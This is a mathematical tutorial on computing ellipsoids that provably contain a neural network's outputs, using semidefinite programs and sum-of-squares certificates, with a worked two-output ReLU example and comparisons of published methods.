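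In code, it is often easier to write each constraint in the few variables it involves and convert it afterwards. *Reach-SDP* (Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) does this with a change of basis. If w = Ev lists the variables of one constraint, then wᵀPw = vᵀ(EᵀPE)v, so EᵀPE is the constraint's contribution to N. The paper applies the program to a linear system controlled by a neural network, and computes an ellipsoid around the states the system can reach in one step. The next state depends on the current state x directly as well as through the network, so the output has the form y = Bx + Cz + c. The only change is that the rows of F for x contain BᵀQ instead of 0.

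### Removing the products of Q and b

The condition R ⪰ 0 is not yet a semidefinite constraint, because FFᵀ contains products of unknowns, as in CᵀQ²C and CᵀQb. F itself is affine in Q and b, and so is N in the multipliers. A Schur complement exploits this. The condition

eeᵀ − N − FFᵀ ⪰ 0

holds exactly when the larger matrix with block rows (eeᵀ − N, F) and (Fᵀ, I) is positive semidefinite, where I is the K × K identity. To check this, multiply the larger matrix on both sides by a vector (v, w), which gives

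vᵀ(eeᵀ − N)v + 2vᵀFw + ‖w‖².

For a given v, the first expression is smallest at w = −Fᵀv, where it equals vᵀ(eeᵀ − N − FFᵀ)v. So it is nonnegative for all v and w exactly when vᵀ(eeᵀ − N − FFᵀ)v is nonnegative for all v. The larger matrix contains no products of unknowns.

The objective needs a change too. The determinant is not concave: on the matrices tI it equals t^K, which curves upwards for K ≥ 2. Its logarithm is, and has its maximum at the same Q. The program is therefore

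minimize −log det Q  subject to  the matrix with block rows (eeᵀ − N, F) and (Fᵀ, I) being positive semidefinite,

over Q, b, τ and nonnegative s, ν and η. This is the order-1 program, the first in the sequence that Chen and colleagues describe. It is convex, and interior-point solvers handle it directly. If we wanted a half-space cᵀy ≤ d instead of an ellipsoid, the left side of the certificate would be d − cᵀy. That is already affine in the unknown d, so no Schur complement would be needed.

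The program always has a feasible point. For a monDEQ, we can set b, ν and η to zero, every s_j to a small number s, and every τ_i to −t with t much smaller than s. Then −N contains the term s‖x − x\*‖² in x and, by monotonicity, a term of at least tm‖z‖² in z. These two terms and the constant 1 outweigh the products of x and z, so a small positive Q is feasible. The same holds for feedforward networks, because each can be rescaled into a monDEQ and rescaling the neurons only rescales the multipliers. The program can still lack an optimal solution. If C has rank less than K, for example because there are fewer hidden neurons than classes, the output set is flat and det Q can grow without limit.

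### Size

With n₀ inputs and n hidden neurons, R has 1 + n₀ + n rows, and the Schur complement adds K more. For the monDEQ of Chen and colleagues, with 784 inputs, 87 hidden neurons and 10 classes, R has 872 rows and the matrix in the program has 882.

The program has far fewer unknowns than this matrix has entries. For an L∞ ball, the unknowns are 784 multipliers for the input set, three multipliers per neuron, K(K + 1)/2 numbers for the symmetric matrix Q, and K for b, which makes 784 + 261 + 55 + 10 = 1,110. (Chen and colleagues count all K² entries of Q and get 1,155.) An L2 ball needs only one multiplier for the input set, which reduces the total to 327 but leaves the matrix the same size. Slope restrictions for all pairs of neurons would add 3,741 multipliers but no rows to the matrix.

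For L∞ balls, Fazlyab and colleagues also tried adding the products of faces that are not opposite each other, and saw no improvement in their numerical tests.

### Two published versions of one program

Two papers derive this program differently. Fazlyab and colleagues give a matrix inequality for networks with one hidden layer and an ellipsoidal input set in Theorem 1, and apply the Schur complement in Lemma 5. In Lemma 2, Chen and colleagues start with a Putinar certificate, which writes a polynomial as a sum of squares plus each constraint times a sum-of-squares multiplier, and restrict it to order 1.

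| | Fazlyab and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | one hidden layer, W = 0 | monDEQ |
| Input set | ellipsoid | L2 or L∞ ball |
| Starting point | S-procedure | order-1 Putinar certificate |
| Matrix condition | M₁ + M₂ + M₃ ⪯ 0 | −M ⪰ 0 |
| Constraints on the neurons | basic constraints and slope restrictions | basic constraints, slope restrictions optional |

The notation A ⪯ 0 means −A ⪰ 0. In the first version, M₁ + M₂ is the matrix N, and M₃ is FFᵀ − eeᵀ. M₁ encodes the input set and M₂ encodes the neurons. The condition is therefore −R ⪯ 0. In the second version, M is the same sum split into more terms, so −M is again R.

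At order 1, the Putinar certificate is equivalent to the S-procedure, although it uses sums of squares where the S-procedure uses nonnegative quadratics and constants. The multipliers have degree 0, so they are constants. A nonnegative quadratic polynomial is always a sum of squares, because its matrix R has nonnegative eigenvalues and each eigenvector contributes one square. The two programs are therefore the same when they use the same network, input set and constraints. For an L2 ball and W = 0, even the multipliers agree up to scaling. Chen and colleagues cite Lemma 5 for their last step.

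The printed formulas contain errors that matter when copied into code. The appendix of Chen and colleagues swaps the multipliers of z ≥ 0 and z ≥ a, which is harmless because both are nonnegative vectors. It also prints the z, z block as T(I − W), which is not symmetric unless TW is, so software that reads only half of the matrix would solve a different problem. In the proof of Lemma 5, Fazlyab and colleagues call a matrix nonnegative, but the proof holds only if it is nonpositive.

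### The running example

The network with outputs y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x) is small enough to solve exactly. With h₂ = x + 1 substituted, the certificate can be written in the outputs alone:

1 − ‖Qy + b‖² = r(y) + s[1 − (y₁ − y₂)²] + τy₁y₂ + ηy₁ + νy₂.

Write q₁₁, q₁₂ and q₂₂ for the entries of Q². Comparing the coefficients of y₁², y₂² and 1 shows that the matrix of r has diagonal entries

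s − q₁₁,  s − q₂₂  and  1 − s − ‖b‖².

A positive semidefinite matrix has no negative diagonal entries, so q₁₁ and q₂₂ are at most s, and s is at most 1. Therefore

(det Q)² = q₁₁q₂₂ − q₁₂² ≤ s² ≤ 1.

Equality requires q₁₁ = q₂₂ = 1, q₁₂ = 0 and b = 0, which means that Q is the identity and the ellipse is the unit disk. The multipliers s = 1, τ = −2 and η = ν = 0 prove that the disk is valid, with no remainder at all:

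1 − y₁² − y₂² = [1 − (y₁ − y₂)²] − 2y₁y₂.

The unit disk, with area π, is the best ellipse that the basic constraints can certify at order 1. The Löwner ellipse of the L-shaped output set has area 2π/(3√3), about 1.21, so the computed ellipse is larger by a factor of 3√3/2, or about 2.6. The proof does not use y₁ ≥ 0 or y₂ ≥ 0, so the disk also contains impossible outputs such as (−1, 0). Adding constraints can shrink the ellipse.

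The answer depends on how the network computes its function. Suppose that the second neuron were ReLU(−x), with y₁ and y₂ simply equal to the two hidden values. The function would be the same, but neither neuron would be stable, and the basic constraints would treat the neurons separately. They would no longer include y₁y₂ = 0 or x = y₁ − y₂. The best certified ellipse is then

y₁² + y₁y₂ + y₂² ≤ 9/8,

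with area 3√3π/4, or about 4.08. Its certificate is

1 − (8/9)(y₁² + y₁y₂ + y₂²) = (x − ⅔(y₁ − y₂))² + (1 − x²) − (4/3)[y₁(y₁ − x) + y₂(y₂ + x)].

The rewired network has the same outputs as the original, but its ellipse is 30% larger because it lacks the linear equation that the stable neuron supplied in the original.

### Random inputs

The program also applies to inputs that vary at random, and Fazlyab and colleagues first presented it for this use. Suppose the input has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. A confidence ellipsoid contains the input with at least a chosen probability p, such as 95%. If the program encloses the image of this ellipsoid in an output ellipsoid, the output lies there with probability at least p, because every input in the first ellipsoid gives an output in the second. The probability can be higher than p, since inputs outside the first ellipsoid may also give outputs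 in the second.

For an input of dimension d, the confidence ellipsoid has the form

(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) ≤ κ.

If the input is Gaussian, κ is the p-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which is 5.99 for d = 2 and p = 95%. If only the mean and covariance are known, κ = d/(1 − p) is large enough for every distribution with that mean and covariance. This follows from Markov's inequality, because the left side has expected value d. For the same d and p, this formula gives κ = 40, so every semi-axis is about 2.6 times as long as in the Gaussian case.

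Fazlyab and colleagues illustrate this on three networks with random weights. Each has two inputs and two outputs, and they have 10, 30 and 50 hidden neurons, so the matrix R has only 13, 33 and 53 rows. The input is Gaussian with mean (1, 1) and variances 1 and 2, so its 95% ellipse has semi-axes of about 2.45 and 3.46. For each network they plot the computed ellipse twice, first with 10,000 sampled outputs and then with the image of the input ellipse. The plots show that the method runs on small networks, but they report no areas or coverage rates that would measure how tight the ellipses are.

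The approach becomes less useful as the input dimension grows. For a 784-pixel image with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in every pixel, the 95% ellipsoid is a ball of radius about 29σ. The program has to cover the worst input in that ball, but random noise is very unlikely to point in the worst direction, so the true chance of leaving the output ellipsoid may be far below 5%. Without the Gaussian assumption, the radius rises to about 125σ.

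## Making the ellipsoid smaller with extra constraints and sum-of-squares certificates

At order 1, the best ellipse for the running example is the unit disk, whose area is 2.6 times that of the Löwner ellipse. We can shrink it by giving the program more valid constraints to combine, with the multipliers still constant, or by keeping the same constraints and allowing polynomial multipliers. Either change gives the exact Löwner ellipse in this example. For a network that takes images as input, adding constraints is feasible, but polynomial multipliers require far too much computation.

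### Why order 1 is loose

As with the single neuron on [−5, 1], we can average an order-1 certificate over points that the network cannot produce. If the constraints hold on average over these points, then ‖Qy + b‖² must average at most 1 over them for every ellipsoid that the program can certify.

In the running example, all four basic constraints hold on average over the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0), even though y₁ ≥ 0 rules out (−1, 0) as an output. The averages of y₁, y₂ and y₁y₂ are zero, and the average of (y₁ − y₂)² is 1. The average of ‖Qy + b‖² is q₁₁ + ‖b‖², where q₁₁ is the first diagonal entry of Q². This average can be at most 1 for a certified ellipse, so q₁₁ ≤ 1. The points (0, 1) and (0, −1) likewise give q₂₂ ≤ 1, whereas q₁₁ and q₂₂ are both 3 in the Löwner ellipse.

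For true outputs, y₁ lies between 0 and 1, so y₁² ≤ y₁ and the mean of y₁² is at most the mean of y₁. The impossible pair violates this because it gives y₁ mean 0 and mean square 1, but the basic constraints don't restrict the relation between the two quantities enough to rule it out.

This matters more for ellipsoids than for half-spaces. To prove that cᵀy ≤ d, we only need to bound a linear function, which depends on the mean of y. To prove containment in an ellipsoid, we need to bound the convex quadratic ‖Qy + b‖² from above, which requires upper bounds on mean squares. Lower bounds hold automatically, because the mean of a square is never less than the square of the mean, but upper bounds have to come from the constraints. The basic constraints help little. The input set limits the mean squares of the inputs, but the ReLU equation only makes the mean of z_i² equal to the mean of z_i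 a_i.

Magron and Wang (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, give an example with the same difficulty and no network. It amounts to maximizing a² + b² + c² over three numbers between −1 and 1 that add up to 2. The maximum is 2, which occurs when two of the numbers are 1 and the third is 0. Order 1 gives only the bound 3, which also follows from adding up a² ≤ 1, b² ≤ 1 and c² ≤ 1. Order 2 gives exactly 2. Extra constraints work here too, because whenever a + b + c = 2,

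2 − a² − b² − c² = 2[(1 − a)(1 − b) + (1 − a)(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − c)].

If we add the three products on the right as constraints, order 1 is also exact.

### More constraints at order 1

For the running example, the interval constraint on h₁ is y₁(1 − y₁) ≥ 0, and the slope restriction between h₁ and h₂ is y₂(1 − y₂) ≥ 0. These are the missing upper bounds on mean squares. With both in the program, the certificate is

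1 − ‖Qy + b‖² = 3[y₁(1 − y₁) + y₂(1 − y₂) − y₁y₂].

The new constraints have multiplier 3, the equation y₁y₂ = 0 has multiplier −3, and there is no remainder. The right side is zero at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the ellipse passes through all three corners of the triangle around the L. Its centre is the triangle's centroid, (⅓, ⅓), so it is the Löwner ellipse.

Both new constraints are products of simpler ones. Since x = y₁ − y₂, multiplying y₁ ≥ 0 by 1 − x ≥ 0 gives y₁(1 − y₁) + y₁y₂ ≥ 0, where y₁y₂ is zero. Multiplying y₂ ≥ 0 by 1 + x ≥ 0 gives the slope restriction. We can multiply any two linear inequalities this way without enlarging the matrix in the program, but each product adds a multiplier. For the monDEQ with 784 inputs and 87 hidden neurons, an L∞ ball has 1,568 faces and the neurons have 174 linear inequalities. There are 272,832 products of a face with a neuron inequality,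 so a practical program has to choose among them.

Tang, Lasserre and Yang (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception*, shorten long lists of constraints with a simple test for those that cannot help. For each constraint g ≥ 0, they compute an order-1 lower bound on g given all the others, and delete the constraint if the bound is at least 0. Deleting it doesn't change the order-1 ellipsoid, because g ≥ 0 already follows from the others using constant multipliers. When they estimated a pendulum's parameters from a long series of measurements, the test removed over 90% of the constraints. In the running example, it would remove an interval constraint on h₂, which repeats 1 − x² ≥ 0, but keep the one on h₁, for which the basic constraints give a lower bound of −1.

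Which constraints are enough depends on how the network computes its function. Suppose again that the second neuron is ReLU(−x), so that the outputs are simply the two hidden values. The interval constraints for the two neurons are still y₁(1 − y₁) ≥ 0 and y₂(1 − y₂) ≥ 0. But the equation y₁y₂ = 0 is no longer available, and the slope restriction is useless, because the ReLU equations reduce it to (y₁ + y₂)² ≥ 0. Order 1 can't prove the Löwner ellipse from these constraints. The missing fact comes from the slacks n₁ = y₁ − x and n₂ = y₂ + x, which are both nonnegative:

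−y₁y₂ = n₁n₂ + (x − y₁ + y₂)² − y₁(y₁ − x) − y₂(y₂ + x).

The last two terms are zero for the network, so adding the constraint n₁n₂ ≥ 0 lets the program prove that −y₁y₂ ≥ 0. Substituting the right side for −y₁y₂ in the earlier certificate proves that the Löwner ellipse contains the rewired network's outputs.

In a larger network, every pair of neurons has several products of this kind. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* limits their number by dividing the unstable neurons into blocks and using products only within a block. A block of s neurons has 2s nonnegative quantities (each neuron's output and its slack), and therefore s(2s + 1) products. Putting all 87 neurons in one block would give 15,225 products, while eight blocks of ten and one of seven give 1,785. The paper suggests grouping neurons with similar incoming weights.

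The same paper measures the gain from better constraints at order 1, although not for ellipsoids around a ReLU network's outputs. In one example, a car suspension's control force cannot exceed 100 newtons, and the program computes an ellipsoid that the system's state never leaves. Replacing a standard quadratic constraint with five designed for the force limit gives an ellipsoid that lies inside the original, and the objective −log det falls from 41.73 to 30.95.

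Another test used random networks with the smooth activation function tanh. Two generic constraints per neuron gave output intervals 39% to 95% wider than nine specially designed ones, depending on the size of the network. But the extra multipliers raised the average running time from 17.6 to 378 seconds for the largest networks, which had 384 neurons.

### Sums of squares and Putinar's theorem

Finding useful constraints by hand takes ingenuity, and we may not know which ones are missing. Polynomial multipliers are a systematic alternative. The multiplier of an equation can be any polynomial, but the multiplier of an inequality must never be negative. Checking that a polynomial of degree 4 or more is never negative is NP-hard in general, so the method instead requires such polynomials to be sums of squares (SOS), which we can check with a semidefinite program.

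Let v be the vector of all monomials of degree at most d, such as 1, x₁, x₁² and x₁x₂. A polynomial f of degree at most 2d is a sum of squares (SOS) exactly when f = vᵀGv for some positive semidefinite matrix G, called a Gram matrix of f. As with quadratics, each eigenvector of G contributes one square. Conversely, each square (aᵀv)² contributes the positive semidefinite matrix aaᵀ to G.

For d = 1, f has only one Gram matrix. For larger d it has many, because different products of monomials can coincide, as x₁² · x₂² and (x₁x₂)² do. Nie and Demmel, in *Minimum Ellipsoid Bounds for Solutions of Polynomial Systems via Sum of Squares*, illustrate this with

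F = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴.

For v = (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂), the matrix with rows (2, −α, 1), (−α, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 2α − 1) satisfies F = vᵀGv for every α. With α = 0 it has a negative diagonal entry, so it is not positive semidefinite. With α = 3 it is, and it gives

F = ½(2x₁² − 3x₂² + x₁x₂)² + ½(x₂² + 3x₁x₂)².

The semidefinite program searches for such an α.

Hilbert proved in 1888 that some polynomials are never negative but are not SOS. The first explicit example, Motzkin's, appeared in 1967. With one variable set to 1, it is x₁⁴x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴ + 1 − 3x₁²x₂², which is nonnegative because an arithmetic mean is never less than the geometric mean. Even so, a theorem that Putinar published in 1993 implies that SOS multipliers miss few proofs on a bounded set.

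Let S be the set of points v with g_j(v) ≥ 0 for all j and h_i(v) = 0 for all i. A Putinar certificate for a polynomial f is an identity

f = σ₀ + Σ σ_j g_j + Σ τ_i h_i,

where σ₀ and the σ_j are SOS and the τ_i are arbitrary polynomials. It proves that f ≥ 0 on S. The theorem is a converse. Suppose that for some number N, the polynomial N − ‖v‖² has a Putinar certificate. Then every polynomial that is strictly positive on S has one too.

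The assumption about N is called the Archimedean condition. It requires a proof of the same form that S lies inside a ball, so it is slightly stronger than compactness. If we already know the radius of a ball that contains S, we can satisfy the condition by adding that ball as a constraint. The theorem puts no limit on the degrees of the multipliers.

Nie and Demmel also describe a related theorem by Schmüdgen, which needs only compactness. Its certificates use SOS multipliers on products of the constraints, like the products we added at order 1. But ℓ inequalities have up to 2^ℓ products, so Putinar's version is usually more practical.

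### The program of order d

Chen and colleagues apply Putinar certificates to the ellipsoid by keeping the order-1 identity but replacing its constant multipliers with polynomials in x and z. Every term has degree at most 2d. The multipliers for L2 and L∞ balls have the following types and degrees, where a_i is again the number entering neuron i.

| Polynomial | Multiplies | Type | Degree at most |
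|---|---|---|---|
| r | nothing (the remainder) | SOS | 2d |
| s_j | constraints on the input | SOS | 2d − 2 |
| τ_i | ReLU equation | any polynomial | 2d − 2 |
| ν_i | z_i ≥ a_i | SOS | 2d − 2 |
| η_i | z_i ≥ 0 | SOS | 2d − 2 |

Chen and colleagues tested only d = 1, where the certificate is just the S-procedure, so their experiments don't show whether higher orders help. In theory, raising d cannot enlarge the ellipsoid, because any certificate of order d is also a certificate of order d + 1.

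Products of Q and b appear at every order. Tang and colleagues remove them in a way that keeps the ellipsoid separate from the large Gram matrix. They replace the left side of the identity, 1 − ‖Qy + b‖², by

1 − (yᵀEy + 2wᵀy + ω),

which is affine in the unknown matrix E, vector w and number ω. They also require the matrix with block rows (E, w) and (wᵀ, ω) to be positive semidefinite. By a Schur complement, this means that ω ≥ wᵀE⁻¹w, so the expression in parentheses is at least (y − μ)ᵀE(y − μ), where μ = −E⁻¹w. If the left side is nonnegative, y therefore lies in the ellipsoid with centre μ and Q² = E. For ten classes, the additional matrix has only 11 rows.

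### The running example at order 2

At order 2, the four basic constraints are enough to prove the Löwner ellipse. Write p = y₁ + y₂. Then

y₁ + y₂ − y₁² − y₂² − y₁y₂ = (1 − p)²(y₁ + y₂) + ½p²[1 − (y₁ − y₂)²] + ½p²(1 − p)² + (1 − 2p²)y₁y₂.

Substituting (y₁ − y₂)² = p² − 4y₁y₂ confirms this, because the terms in p³, p⁴ and p²y₁y₂ cancel and both sides equal p − p² + y₁y₂. Three times the left side is 1 − ‖Qy + b‖² for the Löwner ellipse.

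The multiplier is (1 − p)² for both y₁ ≥ 0 and y₂ ≥ 0, and ½p² for the perturbation set. These multipliers are squares of degree 2, the highest degree allowed at order 2. The remainder ½p²(1 − p)² is a square of degree 4. The multiplier of y₁y₂ = 0 is 1 − 2p², which can be negative because the constraint is an equation.

The multiplier (1 − p)² also excludes the impossible pair that made order 1 loose. Order 1 only required y₁ to be nonnegative on average, but order 2 also requires (1 − p)²y₁ to be nonnegative on average. This product is 0 at (1, 0) and −4 at (−1, 0), so its average over the pair is −2. More generally, order 2 requires each inequality to hold on average after it is multiplied by the square of any affine function, so a surplus at one point can't offset a violation at another.

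### Convergence to the smallest ellipsoid

For larger networks, we can't expect exactness at order 2. But if the output set is not flat, the volumes converge to that of the Löwner ellipsoid as d grows. To apply Putinar's theorem, we first need the Archimedean condition, and ReLU networks satisfy it without an added ball constraint. The proof for feedforward networks relies on the identity

a_i² − z_i² = (a_i − z_i)² − 2z_i(z_i − a_i).

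The right side is a square plus a multiple of the ReLU equation, so a Putinar certificate that bounds a_i² also gives one that bounds z_i².

In the first layer, a_i = U_i x + u_i, and its value at x\* is a constant, a_i\*. The quadratic

2(a_i\*)² + 2‖U_i‖²‖x − x\*‖² − a_i²

is never negative and is therefore SOS. The constraints on X bound ‖x − x\*‖² by ε² for an L2 ball, or by 784ε² for an L∞ ball with 784 inputs. This bounds a_i² and hence z_i². The numbers entering the second layer are affine functions of these z_i, so we can repeat the argument layer by layer. Adding up the bounds gives a certificate for N − ‖x‖² − ‖z‖², with N large enough.

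A monDEQ has no first layer, but strong monotonicity replaces the repeated argument. Recall that vᵀ(I − W)v ≥ m‖v‖² for every v. Then

‖Ux + u‖²/m² − ‖z‖² = ‖z − (Ux + u)/m‖² + (2/m)[zᵀ(I − W)z − m‖z‖²] − (2/m)Σ z_i(z_i − a_i).

The term in square brackets is a nonnegative quadratic, so it is SOS, and the last sum is a multiple of the ReLU equations. This bounds ‖z‖² by a quadratic in x, and the constraints on X bound that quadratic.

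Now let (Q\*, b\*) describe the Löwner ellipsoid. Putinar's theorem does not apply to 1 − ‖Q\*y + b\*‖² itself, because this polynomial is zero wherever the output set touches the ellipsoid, and the theorem needs a strictly positive one. So we enlarge the ellipsoid slightly, to ‖Q\*y + b\*‖ ≤ 1 + δ with δ > 0. The polynomial

1 − ‖Q\*y + b\*‖²/(1 + δ)²

is at least 1 − 1/(1 + δ)² on the output set, which is positive, so it has a Putinar certificate of some order d. The program of that order therefore finds an ellipsoid with at most (1 + δ)^K times the minimum volume, where K is the number of classes. Since δ can be as small as we like and the volume never increases with d, the volumes converge to the minimum. The ellipsoids converge too, because the Löwner ellipsoid is unique.

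Nie and Demmel used a similar enlargement argument well before the work on neural networks, to bound the solutions of polynomial systems with uncertain parameters. Those parameters correspond to the variables that do not appear in the ellipsoid. Nie and Demmel minimized the trace of the shape matrix Σ, which is the sum of the squared semi-axes, instead of the volume. The trace is linear in Σ, so a standard SDP solver can handle it. It is also small only when every axis is short, whereas a single short axis can make the volume small.

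In the running example, the ellipse of least trace has centre (⅜, ⅜) and area 1.25, about 3% more than the Löwner ellipse. The trace depends on the units of each score, so rescaling the scores can change which ellipsoid has the least trace. Tang and colleagues prove convergence for the least-volume version.

Known results on the speed of convergence are of little practical help. According to Nie and Demmel, the degree bounds known when they wrote were exponential, and the degree may have to grow like 1/ε, where ε is now the smallest value that the polynomial being certified takes on the set. For an ellipsoid in ten dimensions with 1% more than the minimum volume, ε is about 0.002. Halving the excess volume roughly halves ε, which would double the degree if it grows like 1/ε. Mathematicians have since proved bounds for general sets that are polynomial in 1/ε, but the exponent grows with the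 number of variables, so these bounds are of no use for a network with hundreds of neurons.

It is also hard to tell when the program has reached the smallest ellipsoid. In polynomial minimization, the ranks of certain matrices in the solution can show that the bound is exact, as Magron and Wang explain. Tang and colleagues note that ellipsoid programs have no such general test. They derive one for convex sets, but output sets are typically not convex. Sampling can provide a test instead. If the certified ellipsoid has the same volume as the smallest ellipsoid around some sampled outputs, no higher order can improve the result. In the running example, the samples x = −1, 0 and 1 are enough because their outputs are the corners of the triangle.

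### The size of the program

With n variables in total, the Gram matrix of the remainder r has one row for each monomial of degree at most d, or (n + d choose d) rows. For the monDEQ with 784 inputs and 87 hidden neurons, n = 871, so the matrix has 872 rows at order 1 and 380,628 at order 2. Storing half of the order-2 matrix in double precision would take about 580 gigabytes. The program would also need about 24 billion linear equations, one for each monomial of degree at most 4, and a further 872-row Gram matrix for each inequality.

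Chen and colleagues put the practical limit of the solver MOSEK at matrices with about 5,000 rows. Under that limit, a program without special structure can have at most 98 variables at order 2 and 29 at order 3, counting both inputs and hidden neurons.

### Using the layers to split the program

In a feedforward network, the constraints on a neuron involve only that neuron and the previous layer. Sparse methods use this to replace the large Gram matrix with several small ones. To find them, we draw a graph with one node for each variable, and join two variables if they appear in the same constraint or if the polynomial to be certified contains their product. A clique is a set of variables that are all joined to each other. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge between two nodes that are not neighbours in the cycle. If it is not chordal, we can add edges until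 it is.

A positive semidefinite matrix whose nonzero entries follow a chordal graph is always a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, one for each maximal clique. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1) has a zero entry for variables 1 and 3. It is the sum of two blocks of ones, one for variables 1 and 2 and the other for variables 2 and 3. At order 1, splitting the matrix this way doesn't change the bound. At higher orders, each multiplier may use only the variables of a clique that contains its constraint's variables. This can loosen the bound at a given order, but Magron and Wang present sparse programs with the same guarantee of convergence as the full ones.

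For deep networks, the cliques are pairs of adjacent layers. A network with two inputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons each has 66 variables, so its unsplit order-2 Gram matrix has 2,278 rows. A pair of adjacent hidden layers has 16 variables, so its Gram matrix has only 153 rows.

The ellipsoid also couples variables. The expansion of ‖Q(Cz + c) + b‖² contains the product of every two neurons in the last hidden layer, unless some coefficient happens to vanish. A half-space adds no such products, because cᵀy is affine in z. The new products make little difference in a deep network, because the last two hidden layers together form a clique that contains them all. But if the outputs also depend directly on the input, as in the control problems of Hu and colleagues, the ellipsoid couples the input to the last hidden layer, and the chain of adjacent layers closes into a loop.

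Splitting does not help much with images. If each of 87 hidden neurons depends on all 784 pixels, the ellipsoid joins all 871 variables into a single clique, and the order-2 matrix still has 380,628 rows. Replacing the ellipsoid with a half-space still leaves cliques of 785 variables, whose matrices have 309,291 rows each. In a monDEQ, W usually connects all the neurons anyway. Convolutional layers are more promising because each of their neurons depends on only a small patch of the image, and Chen and colleagues suggest sparse methods for them as future work.

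Adding constraints can also undo the splitting. A slope restriction between neurons in distant layers links variables that were separate, and enough of these links merge all the cliques into one.

### Results beyond order 1

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, tested polynomial multipliers on ReLU networks, using cliques of adjacent layers. They left out slope restrictions to keep the cliques small. Their method bounds the output set with a polytope instead of an ellipsoid, computing one half-space at a time.

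On a network with two inputs, two outputs and eight hidden layers of eight neurons, multipliers of degree 2 brought the bounds close to the true output set. With multipliers of the lowest degree, the bounds were only as tight as those of DeepSDP, an implementation of the quadratic-constraint program of Fazlyab and colleagues. The improvement therefore came from the higher degree, not the sparse formulation.

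The higher-degree programs also took much longer to solve. On ReLU networks with eight neurons per layer, degree-2 multipliers scaled poorly as the number of layers grew, while the sparse program with the lowest degree scaled better than DeepSDP. All these networks had random weights, and Newton and Papachristodoulou leave real networks to future work. Their results are good evidence, though only for small networks, that order 1 can leave a large gap that polynomial multipliers close. The gain could be larger for ellipsoids, since bounding a convex quadratic is harder than bounding a linear function, but they did not test this.

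Tang and colleagues computed ellipsoids with SOS programs to estimate parameters and to locate objects in camera images. They found that the program works very well on simple examples, but the solver has serious numerical problems when the set is nonconvex or has many constraints. They attribute these problems to the log det objective, which a standard linear SDP cannot express.

The remedy is to fix the shape of the ellipsoid in advance, using the covariance matrix of points sampled from the set, and to optimize only its centre and size. This removes the log det term. The certificate still covers the whole set, so a poor sample can make the ellipsoid larger than necessary but not invalid. For the running example with x uniform on [−1, 1], the smallest enclosing ellipse with the shape given by the exact covariance has area 1.227, compared with 1.209 for the Löwner ellipse.

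## Deep networks: one layer at a time or all layers at once

For a network with several hidden layers, we can enclose the first layer's values in an ellipsoid, use that ellipsoid as the input set for the second layer, and continue until we reach the outputs. Alternatively, we can put the constraints of every layer into one program and compute only the final ellipsoid. The single program is larger, but with the same constraints it never gives a looser bound than the layer-by-layer method. Its bounds still loosen as the network gets deeper.

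### One layer at a time

Suppose we have proved that the values z^k of hidden layer k satisfy ‖Q_k z^k + b_k‖ ≤ 1. To find an ellipsoid containing the values z^(k+1) of the next layer, we solve the order-1 program for one hidden layer, replacing the constraints on X with 1 − ‖Q_k z^k + b_k‖² ≥ 0. At the last layer, the program encloses the outputs instead. Each ellipsoid contains every value the network can produce from points in the previous one, so the last ellipsoid contains f(X).

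Bounding one layer at a time loses information because it replaces the exact set of possible values of z^k with an ellipsoid, which captures correlations between neurons only roughly. Passing on the exact set would lose nothing in a plain feedforward network, since the later layers depend on the input only through z^k.

In the running example, the outputs are y₁ = ReLU(x) and y₂ = ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1]. Let us add a second-layer neuron whose input is y₁ + y₂ − 1. One of y₁ and y₂ is always zero and the other is at most 1, so this neuron is never active. But the Löwner ellipse around the L-shaped set contains the point (⅔, ⅔), where the neuron's input is ⅓. Even the best possible ellipse therefore makes the neuron look unstable. If we keep the first layer's constraints, constant multipliers are enough to prove that it is inactive:

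1 − y₁ − y₂ = ½(1 − y₁ − y₂)² + ½[1 − (y₁ − y₂)²] − 2y₁y₂.

The proof depends on the equation y₁y₂ = 0, which the ellipse cannot express.

The joint program can also reproduce any result of the layer-by-layer method. For two hidden layers, the two certificates have the form

1 − ‖Q₁z¹ + b₁‖² = r₁ + G₁,
1 − ‖Q₂y + b₂‖² = r₂ + s(1 − ‖Q₁z¹ + b₁‖²) + G₂,

where G₁ and G₂ are weighted sums of constraints, r₁ and r₂ are never negative, and s ≥ 0. Substituting the first line into the second gives

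1 − ‖Q₂y + b₂‖² = (r₂ + sr₁) + (sG₁ + G₂).

This is a certificate for the joint program, and it proves the same final ellipsoid. The joint program may find a smaller one.

Working layer by layer keeps each program from growing with depth. For a network with two inputs, two outputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons, the joint program's matrix has 405 rows, while the largest matrix in the layer-by-layer method has 301. With 20 hidden layers, the joint matrix would have 2,005 rows, and the largest layer-by-layer matrix would still have 301. However, each intermediate ellipsoid has 100 dimensions, so its Q and b contain 5,150 unknowns, compared with five for the final ellipse.

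### Flat ellipsoids between layers

In their paper on probabilistic verification, Fazlyab and colleagues describe a slightly different layer-by-layer method. They map each ellipsoid through the next weight matrix, W, and use the image as the input set for the next program. If the ellipsoid has shape matrix Σ, its image has shape matrix WΣWᵀ. This step is exact, but it only works if no layer is wider than the one before it and every weight matrix has full rank.

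The running example violates this condition in its first layer. Its two hidden neurons are ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 1), so the step before ReLU maps the input x to the pair (x, x + 1). The image of [−1, 1] is the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 2). Here Σ = 1 and W is a column of two ones, so all four entries of WΣWᵀ are 1. This matrix has no inverse, but the next program requires one. The rank of WΣWᵀ cannot exceed the width of the earlier layer, so a layer wider than the one before it always produces a flat ellipsoid.

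For such networks, Fazlyab and colleagues switch to the joint program. We can also keep the ellipsoid around z^k and leave W inside the next program, as in the version above. A third option is to thicken the flat ellipsoid by adding δI to its shape matrix WΣWᵀ, for a small δ > 0. The thicker ellipsoid contains the flat one, so the result is still valid.

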